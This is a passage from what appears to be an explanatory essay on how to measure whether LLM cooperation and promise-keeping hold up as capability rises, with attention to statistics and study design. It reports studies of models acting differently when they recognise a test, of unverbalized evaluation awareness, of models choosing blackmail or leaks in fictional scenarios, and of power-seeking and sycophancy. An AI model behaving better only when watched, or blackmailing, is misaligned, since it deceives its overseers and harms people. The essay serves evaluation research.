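| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. Averaging the models hides much of this variation, because cooperation often rose in some while it fell in others. The average across all five varied by only 15 percentage points, while three of the individual models varied by more than that.

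Each prompt also described the model as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when called selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. The instruction may be ambiguous, since a cooperative suspect could be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues cannot say why the scale matters. One possibility is that models handle small decimals differently because such payoffs are rare in their training data.

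Rescaling is a useful check on any test of cooperation because changing the units should have no effect. If a model's cooperation rate moves by 20 points when only the units change, a 10-point fall between two models, measured in only one set of units, is weak evidence that a property has declined.

### When the score changes but the inclination doesn't

Suppose a model is inclined to cooperate in 10% of prisoner's dilemmas, but gets confused and chooses at random in 60% of them. It then cooperates in 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34% of games. A stronger successor with the same inclination chooses at random in only 10% of games, so it cooperates in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. The cooperation rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, although the inclination to cooperate has not changed.

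A researcher can use a second game to tell the difference. In the harmony game, where cooperating is best for everyone, the weaker model would cooperate 70% of the time and the stronger one 95%. If each model gets confused equally often in both games, the researcher can work out its rate of confusion and recover the 10% inclination that both models share.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a fuller version of this method. It jointly estimates how much a model values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and how imperfectly the model chooses, for example whether it looks only one round ahead or tends to repeat its last move. Estimates from one social dilemma helped to predict the same model's choices in others, while estimates from standard tests that isolate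 one preference at a time did not do so consistently. A model may show concern for others in such a test and still put itself first when its interests conflict with theirs.

A real loss can be hidden if models cooperate more when they recognise a test. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, it scores 58%. Its successor also cooperates 90% of the time when it recognises a test, but only 40% of the time otherwise. Because the successor recognises 80% of tests, it scores 80%, even though it cooperates less in real use.

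Researchers cannot correct for this with a simple rule about model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that recognition of tests rose regularly with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such regularity within model families. It measured how well a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell tests from ordinary prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score was 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.75 at 14 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest.

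Asking the model whether it noticed a test is not a reliable alternative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a prompt as a test only when asked, not while answering it. The paper describes a model trained to add a marker to its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Researchers can use such a model to check whether their methods detect recognition that is missing from the reasoning.

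### What eight models can show

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the correlation between general capability and the number of tasks completed was 0.16 across eight models. To see how uncertain this figure is, one can convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 0.161 and the standard error is 1/√5 = 0.447. The 95% interval for z is 0.161 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.715 to 1.038. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78. The data therefore fit a strong tendency for capable models to do better, a fairly strong tendency for them to do worse, or no tendency at all. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent draws from some larger population, but four of the eight came from OpenAI.

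With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A study needs about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. With eight, it has about an 11% chance, and it would miss even a true correlation of 0.7 about half the time.

The claim that capability does not predict cooperation can mean several things. The study shows that greater capability is not enough to ensure cooperation, because o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, which is a counterexample whatever the correlation across all eight models. The study does not show that capability and cooperation are unrelated in general, or that making a particular model more capable would leave its cooperation unchanged.

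A correlation of zero can also hide a strong relationship. In the ten-round game, the players' best equilibrium earnings went from 30 to 10 and back to 30 as they gained abilities. If the three stages are equally far apart in capability, the correlation between capability and earnings is zero, even though capability completely determines earnings.

Small samples can produce false patterns as well as miss real ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models. One score measured how often a model judged harmless records of agents' actions to be harmless, and the other measured how little of a harmful task it completed. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

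### Comparing safety scores with general capability

Larger comparisons exist for safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these tests measure safety and which mostly measure general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They began with models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put every test on a common scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among models fine-tuned for chat. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table gives some results for chat models, with higher scores on the safety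 tests counted as safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Seeking less power and doing less harm in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse on the two tests of propensity. Opus 5 showed a similar gap between competence and compliance in the vending test. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that more capable models always do worse on tests of propensity, and recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability.

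The method also shows that the choice of capability measure matters. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with the capability score. If they are that noisy a measure, a true correlation of 0.5 between capability and cooperation would appear as about 0.31 (0.5 × 0.62).

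A high correlation between capability and cooperation across models doesn't show that cooperation rises with every increase in capability. The earlier sequence of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 has a rank correlation of 0.8 with capability despite its dip. Combining models from different developers can be even more misleading. Suppose one developer's models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and cooperate 30%, 25% and 20% of the time, while another's have capabilities of 4, 5 and 6 and cooperate 70%, 65% and 60% of the time. Cooperation falls as each developer's models become more capable, but the Pearson correlation across all six models is 0.76.

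Later studies have found weaker or less stable relationships between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings from the same kind of public voting. Wang and colleagues found that models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safety was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40. Among models from the same developer, it was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

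Their study also shows how incompetence can be mistaken for safety. One of the tests, AgentHarm, gives a model the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, although it had the second-lowest score on a difficult science test.

### A better test

To test whether agents keep their promises as reliably when they become more capable, researchers could compare successive models from one developer, since cooperation varies so much between developers, or copies of one model saved during training. If promise-keeping fell between releases, that would count against the assumption that agents keep their cooperative properties from one release to the next, even if a change in training caused the fall.

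Tilli recommends measuring one property at a time with many different tasks. In tests of promise-keeping, for example, an agent might promise to deliver goods at a fixed price before its costs rise, to leave a file alone while a colleague edits it, or to share a reward. Each task should come in several wordings, with neutral labels and different units. Some should closely resemble real work, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. If the scores on different tasks rise and fall together, they probably reflect a single property. If they don't, a change on one task is weak evidence about promise-keeping in general.

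The researchers would also need to measure competence separately. They could pair each task with one in which keeping the promise is the most profitable choice. A model that breaks the promise there has probably misunderstood the task or made a mistake in carrying it out. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly used easy questions so that a lack of ability would not limit the results. The propensities they estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others.

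Researchers should test each model on the same tasks after brief and long reasoning. They should measure the length of that reasoning by counting the tokens the model produces, because the developer's effort setting is a poor measure of it. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the setting altered the length of the reasoning only modestly, and hardly at all in arithmetic. Researchers should look at individual games as well as averages. In the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini contributed more on average at higher effort, but it typically stuck to a fixed contribution at low and medium effort and swung between cooperating and defecting at high effort.

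The researchers could look for conflicting properties by raising or lowering a second property and checking whether promise-keeping changes. The made-up figures below show how often two models keep their promises when their persistence at a task is low and when it is high.

| | Low persistence | High persistence |
|---|---|---|
| **Older model** | 90% | 85% |
| **Newer model** | 92% | 70% |

The newer model has not lost the property, because it keeps slightly more promises than the older one when persistence is low. But its promise-keeping falls by 22 points when persistence is high, compared with 5 for the older model, and a test at low persistence alone would not reveal this larger drop.

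Instructions are the easiest way to change the second property. Romero and colleagues propose using them to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then measuring where it ends up. The measurement is essential because some models told to be selfish in the payoff-scaling experiment cooperated more. Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos moved Llama 3 8B's probability of cooperating from 0% to about 93% by setting the strength of one internal pattern, while the model's text stayed fluent. However, when they derived the pattern again from new prompts, the new pattern was nearly unrelated to the first, and setting its strength in the same way had little effect.

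### Which results would count for or against monotonicity?

This design needs few models but many trials. If the older model keeps 80% of its promises, detecting a fall to 75% with 80% power takes about 1,100 trials per model. Detecting a fall to 60% takes only about 80 per model. The trials need to cover many different situations, because a thousand answers to one prompt provide little evidence of how a model behaves on any other prompt.

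Strictly, monotonicity rules out even a tiny fall in a cooperative property, but no experiment can exclude one. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a fall would matter, for example 5 percentage points. A larger fall would count against monotonicity if it appeared across most tasks and wordings while competence stayed the same or improved, and if differences in how often the agents recognised tests did not explain it. The fall should also reappear in new tasks, since the first result could be a false alarm. Across ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

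If promise-keeping fell when one model thought for longer, differences in training could not explain the fall. If it fell only at high persistence, that would be evidence that promise-keeping under pressure can fall as capability rises, but not that promise-keeping in general can. If it fell with only one wording, the result would mostly be evidence about that wording.

To support monotonicity, the results would have to exclude a fall of more than 5 points at every step, because a small study that found no fall would usually have missed one if it existed. If two models each had 1,100 trials and both kept 80% of their promises, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −3 to +3 points, which meets this standard. With 100 trials each, the interval would run from about −11 to +11 points, so a fall of more than 5 points would remain possible. Even a series of successful comparisons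 would support monotonicity only for the property, path and range of capability that the researchers tested.
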